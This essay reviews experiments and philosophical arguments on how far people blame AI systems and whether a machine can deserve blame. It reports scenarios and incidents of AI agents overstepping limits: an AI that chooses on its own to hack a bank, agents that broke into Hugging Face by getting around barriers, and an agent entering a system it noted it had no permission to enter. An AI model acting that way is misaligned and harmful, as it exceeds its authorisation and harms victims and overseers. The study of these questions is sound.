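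A good record had a larger effect, at least in a direct comparison. When the computer and the doctor each succeeded 75 percent of the time, 7 percent of participants chose the computer. When the computer succeeded 95 percent of the time, 72 percent did. The computer's advantage disappeared when other participants read the same success rates but rated only the computer or only the doctor. People may need to see the two side by side before a better record outweighs their dislike of letting a machine decide.

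A person can object to a machine making a decision without thinking the machine can't be blamed. Someone who believes that no computer should order surgery on a child may, if one does, blame the hospital, the computer, or both. The belief that machines lack feelings might therefore explain much of people's reluctance to let machines make decisions, but much less of their reluctance to blame them.

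### Giving an AI a dog and a favourite film

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, the psychologist Minjoo Joo (2024) measured blame itself. She asked whether people who see more mind in an AI blame it more, and whether they then blame the humans around it less. She ran three studies in January and February 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released.

In the first study, 180 people each read three of five stories based on real events. In one, photo software labelled a man's African American friends as gorillas, and in another, an AI put high-status staff first in line for COVID-19 vaccines. Joo measured perceived agency by asking participants to rate, on seven-point scales, how far the AI was aware of what was happening around it, could plan and could make intentional decisions. She measured perceived experience the same way, asking how far it could feel emotions and had a personality.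 Participants then divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government.

On average, the AI received 7.8 percent of the responsibility, the programmer 40.5, the company 34.8 and the government 16.9. Each extra point of perceived mind was associated with about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company. The programmer's and government's shares did not fall significantly.

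In the second study, Joo gave some participants a reason to see a mind in the AI. They read about Tay, an AI for distributing vaccines, described as a tall 30-year-old man who liked coffee and hiking, had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. Others read about an AI-powered program that did the same work. A second pair of stories concerned the censorship of news. This time, the 163 participants rated each party's fault on a separate scale from 1 to 7.

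In the third study, 101 participants read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. In one version, the AI was Tony, a "fun-loving guy" who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions. The story explained what the programmer, the company and its AI management team had each done, and participants again divided 100 percent.

| Study and measure | Party | AI with a mind | Plain AI |
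|---|---|---|---|
| Second, fault from 1 to 7 | AI | 3.03 | 2.36 |
| Second, fault from 1 to 7 | Company | 6.04 | 5.63 |
| Third, share of 100 percent | AI | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| Third, share of 100 percent | Company | 23.2 | 29.5 |

In both studies, participants blamed the AI more when it was given a mind. The company's share of the blame fell only in the studies where participants had a fixed total to divide. When they used separate scales, the company's rating rose slightly but not significantly. The programmer's share did not fall in the third study either, so there is little evidence that people excuse humans in general when they see a mind in the machine. Joo also cautions that this result depends on how she measured blame.

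The evidence for the increase in blame is better, but still modest. Joo's third study used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction, and the p-values were .04 for the AI and .045 for the company. Two-tailed tests would have roughly doubled both, putting them above the usual .05 limit for significance. Also, unlike the plain AI, Tony had a name, a sex, a hobby and the ability to make intentional decisions, and any of these might have raised the blame. He still received a smaller share of the blame than any other party.

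The studies also disagree about whether feeling matters. In Joo's first study, each extra point of perceived experience went with 4.1 percentage points more responsibility for the AI, and each extra point of agency with 1. Zhang and colleagues found an effect of agency but none of experience. One reason may be that Joo's participants decided for themselves how much the AI could feel, and most thought it could feel almost nothing. The average was 1.57 out of 7, so the result depends heavily on a minority who saw some feeling or personality in the software. Those people may also hold machines responsible more readily for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by telling participants what the machine could do, but they did not ask about blame, so it remains unclear whether seeing feeling in a machine makes people blame it more.

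Researchers have studied self-awareness even less. Joo counted being "aware of what is happening around him" as part of agency, while Zhang and colleagues counted being aware of things as part of experience. Neither measure referred to awareness of oneself, and the other studies described here did not measure that separately. These experiments provide no evidence that believing a machine lacks self-awareness affects how much people blame it, though many people give that as a reason for not blaming machines.

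Joo found that participants who read about Tay blamed him more than the plain program, but did not like him less, trust him less or feel more threatened by him. Joo suggests that they may have assigned fault without hostility. If so, they judged what he had done but felt little of what Strawson called resentment.

### Beliefs about machines in general

A 2026 study of mock jurors seems to conflict with Joo's results, because people's ratings of everyday AI barely correlated with the fault they assigned (0.12 and 0.11). In Joo's first study, the responsibility people assigned to the AI correlated with how much agency (0.36) and experience (0.39) they thought it had. A correlation of 0.12 accounts for about 1 percent of the variation, and one of 0.39 for about 15 percent.

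Joo's participants, however, rated the same AI they later judged, while the jurors rated everyday AI. A person can think that AI systems are just statistics and still decide that a particular one knew what it was doing. Studies of human wrongdoing suggest that such general beliefs may have little influence on how people judge particular cases.

The largest of these studies, *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For* (Monroe, Brady and Malle, 2016), tested the effects of weakening people's belief in free will. About half of the 1,080 participants restated sentences in their own words, such as one saying that brain activity determines all behaviour, while the rest restated neutral facts about science. Agreement with "I have free will" averaged 66.8 out of 100 in the first group and 82.6 in the second. Some participants then learned that one worker had taken 80 cents from another, and the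 two groups blamed the thief about equally. The first group was also no more likely to steal when given the chance.

Monroe and colleagues then tested whether blame depends more on general beliefs about free will or on beliefs about a particular person's choice. After the same rewriting exercise, 191 students watched a video in which a woman took $10 from her partner in a game. In one version she chose to take it, and in the other a die decided the amount. Whether she had a choice accounted for about a quarter of the variation in blame, while the exercise's challenge to free will had no significant effect. The students seem to have considered whether she had a choice rather than what they had just read about people in general.

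All the wrongdoers in these experiments were human, and people may rely more on general beliefs when they judge something unfamiliar. But if people judge machines as they judge humans, asking someone whether AI is conscious will not reveal much about whether she would blame the program that rejected her loan. Even beliefs about a particular machine's feelings do not fully determine whether people hold it accountable, since some students held Robovie accountable without thinking it had feelings.

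The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because the difference in blame between Tony and the plain AI in Joo's third study is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17, not much above the jurors' 0.12. However, the description raised perceived mind only part of the way to a human level, so a machine that people thought had a full human mind might make a larger difference. Most of the jurors may also have given everyday AI similar ratings, which would leave little variation to correlate with blame. Either way, people's beliefs about machine minds explain only a small part of the blame they assign in these studies.

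### When harm changes the mind people see

Seeing a mind in something may lead people to blame it, but a harmful event may also change how much mind they see. Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner found in 2013 that people saw more mind in a robot after reading that someone had deliberately harmed it, and that the same was true of a corpse and a patient in a vegetative state. The robot in that study was the victim, but people might also see more mind in a robot that causes harm, if wanting a culprit leads them to see purpose in whatever hurt them. For example, a driver whose navigation system sends her into a river may say that it was trying to hurt her.

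People may blame a machine first and then credit it with a mind that justifies the blame, which could partly explain the correlations in two of the studies. In the first experiment by Monroe, Dillon and Malle, volunteers rated blame before they said whether the character could choose. Someone who had just blamed the cyborg seven times had a reason to decide that it could have acted otherwise. Joo's participants also read about the wrongdoing before they rated the AI's mind. In later studies, Joo mostly avoided this problem by randomly choosing which participants read about an AI with a mind.

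There is also some evidence that a bad outcome makes people see less mind in whatever caused it. In one of Bigman and Gray's studies, a colonel or a computer ordered a missile strike that either killed a terrorist or missed him and killed four children. Participants rated how much mind the colonel or computer had, and the average across both was 2.89 out of 5 when the strike killed the terrorist and 2.56 when it killed the children.

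How much mind people see in a machine that does harm may depend partly on the kind of harm. A missile that hits the wrong target suggests poor planning, and these ratings measure the ability to plan, among other things. A machine that gets around a barrier to reach something it is not allowed to have looks more as if it planned its actions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did this kind of harm, and people who read about the attack might see more mind in them because of it. These experiments did not compare harm that machines do by mistake with harm they do by outwitting people.

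## Whether more autonomy and better reasoning bring more blame

Only a minority of people refuse to blame machines at all, so the prediction that people will keep holding back as machines improve overstates how much they hold back now. The prediction could still be roughly right if that minority doesn't shrink and everyone else keeps giving machines only modest blame. Experimenters have tested part of this by describing machines with more or less autonomy and comparing how much people blame each one.

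### Calling a machine a robot

Dawtry and Callan (2024), in *Hazardous machinery*, found that a label alone can raise blame slightly. They wrote 24 short accounts of accidents in manufacturing, health care and other settings. In one, a worker is repairing a conveyor belt at a car plant when a sharp metal rod goes through his shoulder. The only difference between versions was whether "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" was moving the rod. The 145 participants each read eight accounts, four about robots and four about machines, and rated on seven-point scales how much agency the robot or machine had and how much it was to blame.

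Calling the machine an autonomous robot raised perceived agency by 0.27 points and blame by 0.29. About half of the increase in blame was associated with the increase in perceived agency. In a second experiment, with 143 new people, the label raised perceived agency by 0.30 and blame by 0.35. Participants also rated whether the robot or machine could have feelings, such as emotions. They thought neither could feel much, and the label didn't change this, so there was no evidence that perceived experience contributed to the extra blame. But these ratings hardly varied, so they could not have explained much, and Dawtry and Callan accept that a machine that did seem to feel might attract more blame.

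A third of a point out of seven is a small effect, and some of it may not be blame. One of the three blame questions asked whether the robot had caused the accident, and people can think a hurricane caused damage without blaming it. Participants also rated agency after reading about the accident, so blaming the robot may have led them to see more agency in it. Dawtry and Callan think this unlikely, because they see no reason for people to blame a robot more than an identical machine unless those people already see something different in it.

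Their third experiment avoids both problems. They dropped the question about causing the harm and had the 282 participants rate the agency of an armed military robot before reading about any harm. They varied how sophisticated the robot was instead of what it was called. The more sophisticated version had better sensors, was better at recognising people and objects and at planning its movements, and needed less human oversight. Participants then read about a raid in which the robot fired its machine gun in unclear circumstances and a girl later died.

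The more sophisticated robot scored 4.24 for agency and 3.53 for blame, compared with 3.15 and 2.95 for the simpler one. Both blame scores are below the middle of the scale, so on average people leaned towards saying the robot was not to blame. They blamed the commanding officer (about 5.0) and the robot's operator (about 4.8) much more, and the robot's sophistication did not significantly change how much they blamed either person.

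This is better evidence that a more capable machine attracts more blame, but it does not show which capability matters. People may expect a robot with excellent sensors to tell a girl from a gunman, and blame it more when it fails, whether or not they think it acts on its own.

### An AI that hacks a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied who makes the decisions in a story about a widely used AI system that hacks hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank and causes millions of dollars in losses. The AI has been talking to a user called Henry Brown, who wants money for a political campaign. In one version, he tells the AI to get money by breaking into the bank. In another, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides that hacking is the best way. In a third, he only tells it about his political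 plans, and the AI decides to seek money as a means to influence, and then to hack the bank.

Carro and Lagnado call these low, medium and high "AI agency", but they varied machine autonomy. About 160 people in the United Kingdom and the United States each read one version and rated the AI and Brown on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
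| User chose the goal and the means | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 73 | 49 |

Blame for the AI rose by about 26 points when it chose the means, but rose no further when it also chose the goal. This plateau suggests that readers mainly care who decided to commit the crime, and that once the AI has made that decision, more independence adds no blame. AI agents in 2026 already choose their own means, as the ones that broke into Hugging Face did. If the plateau is real, more autonomous machines may not attract much more blame than these agents do.

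The second step may have had some effect, though probably a smaller one than the first. With just over 50 people in each group and widely varying ratings, the true difference between the last two versions could be as large as about 11 points in either direction, still well short of the first step's 26. Some readers may also have given the AI no blame on principle. If a fifth did so and the rest gave it 92, the average would be about 74, with little room for greater autonomy to raise it.

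Readers' blame of Brown is another reason for doubt. They blamed him as much when he only mentioned his political plans as when he asked an AI to get him money without saying how. One would expect them to blame him less when he had asked for nothing. Some readers may have missed how much the two versions differed, in which case the plateau could come from the way the story was written.

The first step has a problem too. The AI goes from following an order to choosing the crime, but Brown also goes from ordering a crime to making a fairly innocent request, so the AI's blame might rise because it has more autonomy or because there is no longer an obvious human villain. In an earlier run of the middle version with 50 people, Carro and Lagnado asked participants to explain their ratings. About 26 percent of the explanations mentioned intent or foresight, 20 percent autonomy, 18 percent a broken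 norm, and only 6 percent capability. Participants seem to have cared more about what the AI and the user meant and decided than about how skilled they were.

### When the AI gives the orders

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles and showed the story to 160 other people. In this story, the AI wants money for its own political campaign, and Brown does the hacking. The AI tells him either to break into the bank or only to generate money, leaving him to decide how. People blamed Brown more than the AI in both versions. Comparing these ratings with those from the original story shows how people judged a human and an AI that did the same thing.

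| What the human or AI did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank on orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the bank | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human more in every row. Obeying an order, rather than choosing the crime, reduced blame by 27 points for the AI but only 7 for Brown. Carro and Lagnado suggest that readers think a man can refuse an order but are less sure that an AI can. If so, people may be less willing to accept obedience as an excuse from machines that often refuse orders.

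The gap between human and AI was 40 points when each was following orders and 20 when each chose the crime. More autonomy therefore seems to narrow the gap in blame without closing it. But the two columns come from separate experiments, and participants in the role-swapped one were about seven years older on average, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

The five experiments had about 690 participants in total, all with English as their first language, and each experiment used a version of the same bank story. Participants were told whether the AI "took the initiative" or was following instructions. After a real incident, people have to work this out from news reports, and the company and the victim may disagree about how independently the machine acted.

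### Reasoning is a separate question

Reasoning is a machine's ability to recognise and weigh the considerations for and against an act. The predictive claim covers both reasoning and autonomy, but a machine can improve in one without improving in the other. A robot lawnmower that looks after a garden all summer has some autonomy but hardly reasons. A chatbot that works through a difficult point of tax law when asked, then waits for the next question, reasons well but has very little autonomy.

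Neither Dawtry and Callan nor Carro and Lagnado varied reasoning by itself, so their results cannot show that better reasoning brings more blame. The military robot's better planning came with better sensors and less oversight. Readers who were told that the bank-hacking AI chose its own means were also told that it had analysed various options, so autonomy and deliberation increased together. Neither pair tested whether blame changes when a machine explains its decision, apologises or says it has a conscience.

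*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review, reports that people see more consciousness in a language model that says things like "I might be wrong", sounds emotional or refers to its own past. In a survey described in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, apparent knowledge mattered less than self-reflection and emotional expression, though the same feature made some people more inclined to see consciousness and others less. None of this research measured blame, and the experiments on blame so far give little reason to think that people blame a machine much more when they see more consciousness in it.

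Visible reasoning might affect blame more directly, by showing what a machine knew, which made a large difference to blame in Stuart and Kneer's experiment. If a log shows an AI agent noting that it has no permission to enter a system and then entering, readers may conclude that it knew it was doing wrong. But if the log shows that the agent misread its instructions and believed it had permission, the agent would have an excuse. Better reasoning could therefore raise or lower blame, depending on what the reasoning reveals. An experiment could test this by keeping the break-in and the machine's autonomy the same and changing only the log.

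### Comparing machines and comparing years

All of these experiments compare reactions to different machines at one time, but the prediction is about how people will react at different times. Readers in 2026 might give an AI that chooses to hack a bank 74 points of blame. By 2036, when such systems might be commonplace, readers of the same story might give it 50 points, or 90, and an experiment run only once can't show which.

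Comparing experiments from different years doesn't solve the problem. In 2021 Stuart and Kneer reported that people blamed a robot somewhat less than an employee who had done the same thing. In 2026 Carro and Lagnado reported that people put more blame on an AI that chose its own means than on its user. These results don't show that blame has risen, because the user had not done the same thing as the AI. When Carro and Lagnado compared a human and an AI in the same role, people blamed the human more, as in the 2021 study.

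Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, argue that surveys need to put the same questions to similar groups of people year after year. They report on one designed to do this, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard artificial minds, has run it with nationally representative samples of Americans since 2021. Most of its questions are about whether AI has a mind and deserves moral concern, so it tracks a possible cause of blame rather than blame itself.

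According to the Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*, Americans saw more mind in AI in 2023 than in 2021, and felt more moral concern for it. ChatGPT came out between those years. The belief that sentient AI already exists has not obviously grown since. Anthis and colleagues found that about 19 percent of American adults held it in 2023. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports 17 percent of 1,099 people in late 2024, and sampling error could explain the difference. Another 45 percent said in 2024 that no such AI existed, and 38 percent were not sure. The institute ran the survey again in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no results from it.

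Other surveys give very different impressions because they ask different questions. In an early study of language models, published in 2024, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that most of their American participants attributed at least some consciousness to the models, according to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults how likely it was that any AI system already had subjective experience, a term they used to cover consciousness. The median answer was 5 percent, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports. A person could think that a chatbot might be very slightly conscious, put the chance at 5 percent, and answer "no" when asked whether sentient AI exists, so she would count as a believer in one study and a sceptic in another.

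Dreksler and colleagues also asked about the future, and put the same questions to 582 AI researchers. These are the median probabilities that AI with subjective experience would exist by each date:

| Date | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| 2100 | 60% | 70% |

Strong majorities of both groups also agreed that an AI they were confident had subjective experience should be held accountable for its actions. Taken together, the answers suggest that many people expect machines to become fit to hold accountable within this century. This is limited evidence against the predictive claim. It is easier to agree in principle that a conscious machine should be held accountable than to resent one that has emptied your bank account. People may also take "accountable" to mean that somebody should correct the machine or switch it off. And the question did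 not cover machines that people think feel nothing, which some people already blame.

Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books, but there was no task in the survey for which most of the researchers thought so. If AI systems come to do such work as well as people, the public will have to conclude either that the systems are conscious or that the work never needed consciousness. Only the first conclusion would make machines seem more like people.

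These surveys also show how participants in the experiments may differ from the wider public. Dawtry and Callan recruited through Prolific, a website where people take studies for pay, as did Carro and Lagnado. In 2024 Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS survey to 1,510 Prolific users as well as to the representative sample, and the two groups differed significantly on 82 percent of the questions. Only 11 percent of the Prolific users thought that sentient AI existed, and on an index of how much mind people see in AI they averaged 40.6, compared with 45.6 for the representative sample. If seeing more mind in a machine leads people to blame it more, the experiments may slightly underestimate how much the wider public would blame it.

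### What could raise blame

Independent action has the most direct evidence for raising blame, although the plateau in the bank story suggests that more of it may not raise blame much further. Human-like design could also matter. Joo found that people blamed an AI more when it had a name and a personality, and developers have commercial reasons to make their products pleasant to talk to.

Some human-like qualities probably have more effect than others, though. In *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis showed each of 1,163 people 26 descriptions of artificial beings. The descriptions varied at random in eleven features, such as autonomy, body and how far the being cooperated with humans, and participants judged how wrong it would be to harm each being. All eleven features affected their answers, and the ability to express emotion and the ability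 to make moral judgements had the largest effects.

Participants, however, were judging the machine as a possible victim, not as a culprit. Ladak and colleagues describe a theory called moral typecasting, which holds that the more people see something as a moral agent, the less they tend to see it as a moral patient, and vice versa. On this theory, a robot that winces and pleads would attract sympathy and might escape some blame for what it does. They also review work by Bastian and colleagues, who found that people link blame to qualities they think of as uniquely human, such as higher-order thinking and civility, and link protection to warmth and emotion. If people judge machines in the same way, a machine that seems good at reasoning would attract more blame than one that seems warm. This would help to explain why perceived agency predicts blame better than perceived experience in most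 of the experiments. But it is an inference from research on how people see other people and how they treat machines as victims, and it still needs to be tested in an experiment that measures blame.

### What could hold it down

The evidence on familiarity is mixed, but it gives little support to the idea that people will see less mind in AI as the novelty wears off and they meet its mistakes every day. Prolific users saw less mind in AI than the general public did, and they were more familiar with it: 64 percent had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent of the public. Pauketat and colleagues found that familiarity probably did not explain the difference. People who read or watched more about AI tended to see more mind in it, so the Prolific users' greater exposure should have raised their ratings. Something else about them, which the survey did not measure, must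 have lowered the ratings. Colombatto and Fleming likewise found that people who were more familiar with AI attributed more consciousness to language models. None of these studies measured blame.

Understanding how AI systems work does not always stop people from seeing minds in them, though someone who knows that a language model produces text by predicting likely continuations may find it odd to be angry with one. Ladak and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Shank and DeSanti in which telling people about an artificial entity's program slightly increased how much mind they attributed to it. *The Embodied Hijack* reports, from a review of other research, that users go on ascribing beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they themselves say have none. Experts are uncertain too. The AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues were more doubtful than the public that conscious AI already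 existed, but less inclined to think that it never would.

One of Carro and Lagnado's experiments comes closer to testing how this kind of knowledge affects blame. They told 160 people that the AI that hacked the bank had two parts, a language model that interpreted the request and worked out the steps, and a tool that carried them out. When the AI had chosen to hack, participants gave the language model 70 points of blame and the tool 79. The average, about 75, is almost the same as the 74 that other participants had given the AI as a whole. Describing the AI as two parts did not make it seem less blameworthy, but blame for the user fell from 50 to 28. The explanation was only a few sentences long and still described the AI as taking the initiative, so a fuller account of how developers train such systems might have more effect.

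Attention to companies could also reduce blame on machines by giving people someone else to be angry with. Only 23 percent of American adults trusted AI companies in 2023, according to the Sentience Institute. Carro and Lagnado tested the idea by adding the AI's developer to the bank story. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had skipped safety tests that might have predicted it, and Brown had left the AI unsupervised while he went out for groceries. The 78 people who read this version blamed the developer most, at 82, followed by the AI at 68 and Brown at 36.

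When the story had no developer, other readers had given Brown 50 and the AI 74. The fall in Brown's blame was just significant (p = .044), even though the new story gave him an extra fault. The fall in the AI's blame was not significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that a new human culprit takes blame from the other human but not from the AI. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, 81 other people gave the developer 78, and blame for both Brown and the AI stayed about the same.

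The contrast between Brown and the AI is less certain than it sounds. Brown's rating fell by 13 points and the AI's by 5, but the difference between the two falls was not significant. With groups of this size, the developer's presence could have lowered the AI's rating by as much as 15 points. Still, the result counts somewhat against Stuart and Kneer's suggestion that people play down a robot's guilt because they are looking for a human to blame. Participants here had a developer who was plainly at fault, and they still gave the AI 68 out of 100.

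Participants in these experiments did not have to choose which party to blame. Outside a survey, a customer who has lost her savings has limited time and will probably complain only to the company or the bank, even if she thinks the AI was just as much at fault. Public anger could therefore focus on companies while people's private opinion of the machine stayed the same or grew harsher.

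## The arguments that a machine cannot deserve blame

Even if people come to blame machines as readily as they blame one another, they could be wrong to do so. Those who think it would be wrong usually give one of four reasons, each of which needs its own answer: that a machine has no soul, that it is not conscious, that it only does what people made it do, or that there is no point in blaming something that cannot feel guilty.

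### The soul argument

1. Only a being with a soul can deserve blame.
2. Machines have no souls.
3. Therefore no machine can deserve blame.

The computing pioneer Alan Turing (1950) answered a similar argument, that machines cannot think because thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to human beings but not to animals or machines. Turing accepted none of this, but he replied in religious terms. If God is all-powerful, he can give a soul to an elephant, and he might do so if the elephant had a brain able to use it. He could do the same for a machine. Turing added that people who built such a machine would not be usurping God's power to create souls, any more than parents do when they have children.

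This reply weakens the second premise, because a believer who accepts it can no longer be sure that something has no soul just because it is a machine. It doesn't show that any machine has a soul, since an all-powerful God could equally well give one to any other object. A believer might also answer that scripture settles which beings have souls. Turing distrusted arguments of that kind, and pointed out that people had once quoted the Bible against Copernicus. A later paper, *God, souls, and Turing*, defends the theological objection as much stronger than Turing allowed.

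But if God might give a soul to a suitable machine, believers need a way to tell which machines are suitable. They would presumably look for understanding, feeling or self-control, which are the subjects of the other arguments.

People who don't believe in souls still blame one another. This is inconsistent only if they accept the first premise, that only souls can deserve blame. A materialist can consistently resent a burglar if she thinks he deserves blame because he knew what he was doing and could have stopped. But then she can't excuse a machine by saying that it has no soul. She has to ask whether the machine knew what it was doing and could have stopped.

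A believer can reply that she is right to blame the burglar but wrong about the reason, because he has a soul and could not deserve blame without it. This reply is coherent, and it makes her mistaken rather than inconsistent, but it gives her no reason to accept the premise.

Believers also need to explain what the soul contributes. Many of them think that a newborn baby has a soul, but nobody blames a newborn, so an adult must have something else that makes blame appropriate. If a machine had that too, such as an understanding of right and wrong, believers would have to say why it still could not deserve blame. They could answer that nothing without a soul can really understand or choose. In that case, the soul matters because it makes understanding and choice possible, and the dispute is about whether a machine could have them without a soul. Most people may already see it that way. In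 experiments by Monroe, Dillon and Malle, belief in souls made no difference to how much people blamed a character, while the character's apparent ability to choose made a large difference.

### The consciousness argument

1. Only a moral agent can deserve blame.
2. Only a conscious being can be a moral agent.
3. Machines are not conscious.
4. Therefore no machine can deserve blame.

The first premise follows from the definition of a moral agent. The second is the most disputed among philosophers. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), Jen Semler argues against it and lists many philosophers who have defended versions of it. One of them, Kenneth Himma, argued in 2009 that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. If he is right, a machine without consciousness that compares two courses of action and chooses one has not deliberated, even if its choice is sensible.

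In *Moral zombies*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) imagines a being that behaves exactly as people do, giving to charity, keeping some promises and betraying some friends, but has no experiences. She calls it a moral zombie and thinks algorithms are a limited version of one. Her argument concerns sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, rather than consciousness in general.

Véliz argues that a being without feelings, or "moral zombie", could not be a moral agent because it would neither understand what it was doing to others nor care. Nobody can know what it means to hurt someone, she argues, without knowing how pain feels. The zombie's so-called values would be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. If a woman asked it to stop standing on her foot because it hurt, and it moved, Véliz doubts that it would be responding to her reason, since it has never felt pain.

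Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and nobody thinks this excuses them from moral demands. Véliz can answer that they have still known fear or grief. She requires only some acquaintance with pleasure and suffering, and points out that people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

Semler objects that a being could know enough about pain without ever feeling it. It could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is wrong, and how pain changes what people do. It would not know what pain feels like, but it would know its obligations and how to meet them. Semler uses a test of moral understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion about a new but similar case. None of these abilities seems to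 require feeling.

Véliz would say that a being could pass this test and remain indifferent. Her example is psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and able to discuss moral arguments but show no remorse or sympathy. She concludes that they cannot appreciate morality. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, in which case a person can lack guilt and still deserve blame. The example also supports at most half of Véliz's case. Psychopaths presumably know what pain feels like but don't care about other people's pain, so the example may show that moral agency requires caring, but not that it requires having felt pain.

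Whether a being can care without feeling is harder to settle. Véliz and Semler both draw on David Hume's view that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act. Véliz concludes that a moral agent needs feelings, but Semler points out that many of Hume's modern followers define a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action, not by how it feels. A teacher can want a whiteboard marker without any particular sensation of wanting. She may want it because she wants to share what she knows, and Semler doubts that this second desire has to involve a feeling either.

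This shows that conscious people often act on desires they are not feeling at the time, but not that a being that had never felt anything could have desires that mattered to it. Véliz has not ruled that out, though, because she doesn't show why caring about something could not consist in reliably protecting it, even when that means giving up other things. The second premise is plausible, but nobody has proved it.

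Semler and Véliz also disagree about reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons for and against an act and to act on them. Semler describes a man who can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would hurt nobody. He responds to reasons if he notices the bystander, counts the injury against the short route, and would have taken that route if nobody had been there. Semler thinks a being could do all this without feelings, which sometimes mislead people anyway. Véliz replies that an agent must feel the pull of a reason, and that nobody can persuade an algorithm, only program it. Her point about persuasion was more convincing in 2021 than it is now, because people often get a language model to change its answer by giving it an argument, and a few of the agents in the Hugging Face attack declined to take part. Véliz could still say that these systems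 only behave as if they had seen a reason, so the two would still disagree about whether seeing a reason involves feeling.

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders challenged the second premise differently, arguing for a "mind-less morality". As Véliz reports, they hold that an agent is morally accountable for a good or evil outcome if it is the source of that outcome. To be morally responsible, it must also have the right intentional states, such as meaning to do harm. On their view, one could identify a trading program as the moral agent behind a loss without first deciding whether it has a mind. Véliz replies that calling something a moral agent already means treating it as a proper target of praise or blame, so an agent cannot be accountable without also being responsible.

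This disagreement is partly about words. Floridi and Sanders use "accountability" to mean something close to causal responsibility, except that the cause must be an agent and not, say, a hurricane. They accept that a program without the right intentional states is not responsible for what it does. Their view therefore allows for mindless moral agents, in a broader sense of the term, but does not show that such an agent could deserve blame. Semler's argument is the stronger objection to the second premise because it keeps the usual, stricter idea of moral agency.

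Someone can accept that moral agency requires consciousness and still doubt the third premise, that machines are not conscious. Véliz admits she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but says she cannot prove it of rocks either, and thinks that anyone who believes algorithms feel should produce evidence. She also suspects that feeling may require a living body, since human fear and sadness involve changes in heartbeat and blood pressure.

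The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson raised this kind of doubt in 1949, when he said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that nobody can feel another person's thoughts either, so people follow a "polite convention" that everyone thinks. He expected Jefferson to extend the convention to a machine that could answer questions about its sonnet well.

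However, people have better grounds for assuming that other people feel, because they share the same kind of body and brain. A language model also learned to write from people who have feelings, so it could describe grief convincingly whether or not it felt any. Turing was asking whether machines could think, and he believed people could answer that without first solving the mysteries of consciousness. If the second premise is true, people can't avoid those mysteries when they ask whether a machine deserves blame.

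Someone who rejects the second premise can blame a machine even if she is certain it feels nothing. But someone who accepts that premise and is unsure about the third needs better evidence about consciousness before she can decide whether the machine deserves blame. That uncertainty may grow, since the AI researchers whom Dreksler and colleagues surveyed thought AI with subjective experience was far more likely to exist by 2034 than in 2024.

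### The programming argument

1. Everything a machine does results from its design, its training and its inputs.
2. The machine did not choose these.
3. No being deserves blame for acts that result entirely from things it did not choose.
4. Therefore no machine deserves blame.

The first premise requires only that a machine's design, training and inputs caused what it did, which is hard to deny. It doesn't require that anyone foresaw or wanted the result. People often put the premise by saying that a machine only does what its programmers tell it to. Turing quotes an early version from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. If this means that machines do only what their makers intend, it is false. OpenAI's models broke the specification OpenAI had written for them. Turing said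 that machines frequently took him by surprise, though he admitted that this was largely because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do.

The second premise is close enough to true. An AI agent that searches the web selects some of its own inputs, but how it selects them depends on its design and training.

The third premise is the most problematic because it also applies to people. Nobody chooses their genes or upbringing, and these, together with later circumstances, may account for everything a person does. When Turing proposed building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it, he compared the machine's initial structure to heredity. He also asked who could be sure that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. Véliz says that people feel no outrage at algorithms partly because algorithms could not have acted otherwise,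 given their design and input. The same may be true of a thief, given his brain and situation.

Some philosophers accept this and conclude that nobody deserves blame for anything. Their position is consistent, but it gives no reason to treat machines differently from people. Anyone who wants to keep blaming people has to reject the third premise and explain what makes a person responsible even though he did not choose his character.

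The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers an explanation that could apply to machines too. He argues that a being has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It acts on goals and on something like beliefs.
- It has more than one course of action open to it.
- Its goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does, so that it would have acted otherwise without them.

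A man who throws a vase in anger passes this test, but a sleepwalker who breaks one does not. The test has no condition about where the man's goals came from.

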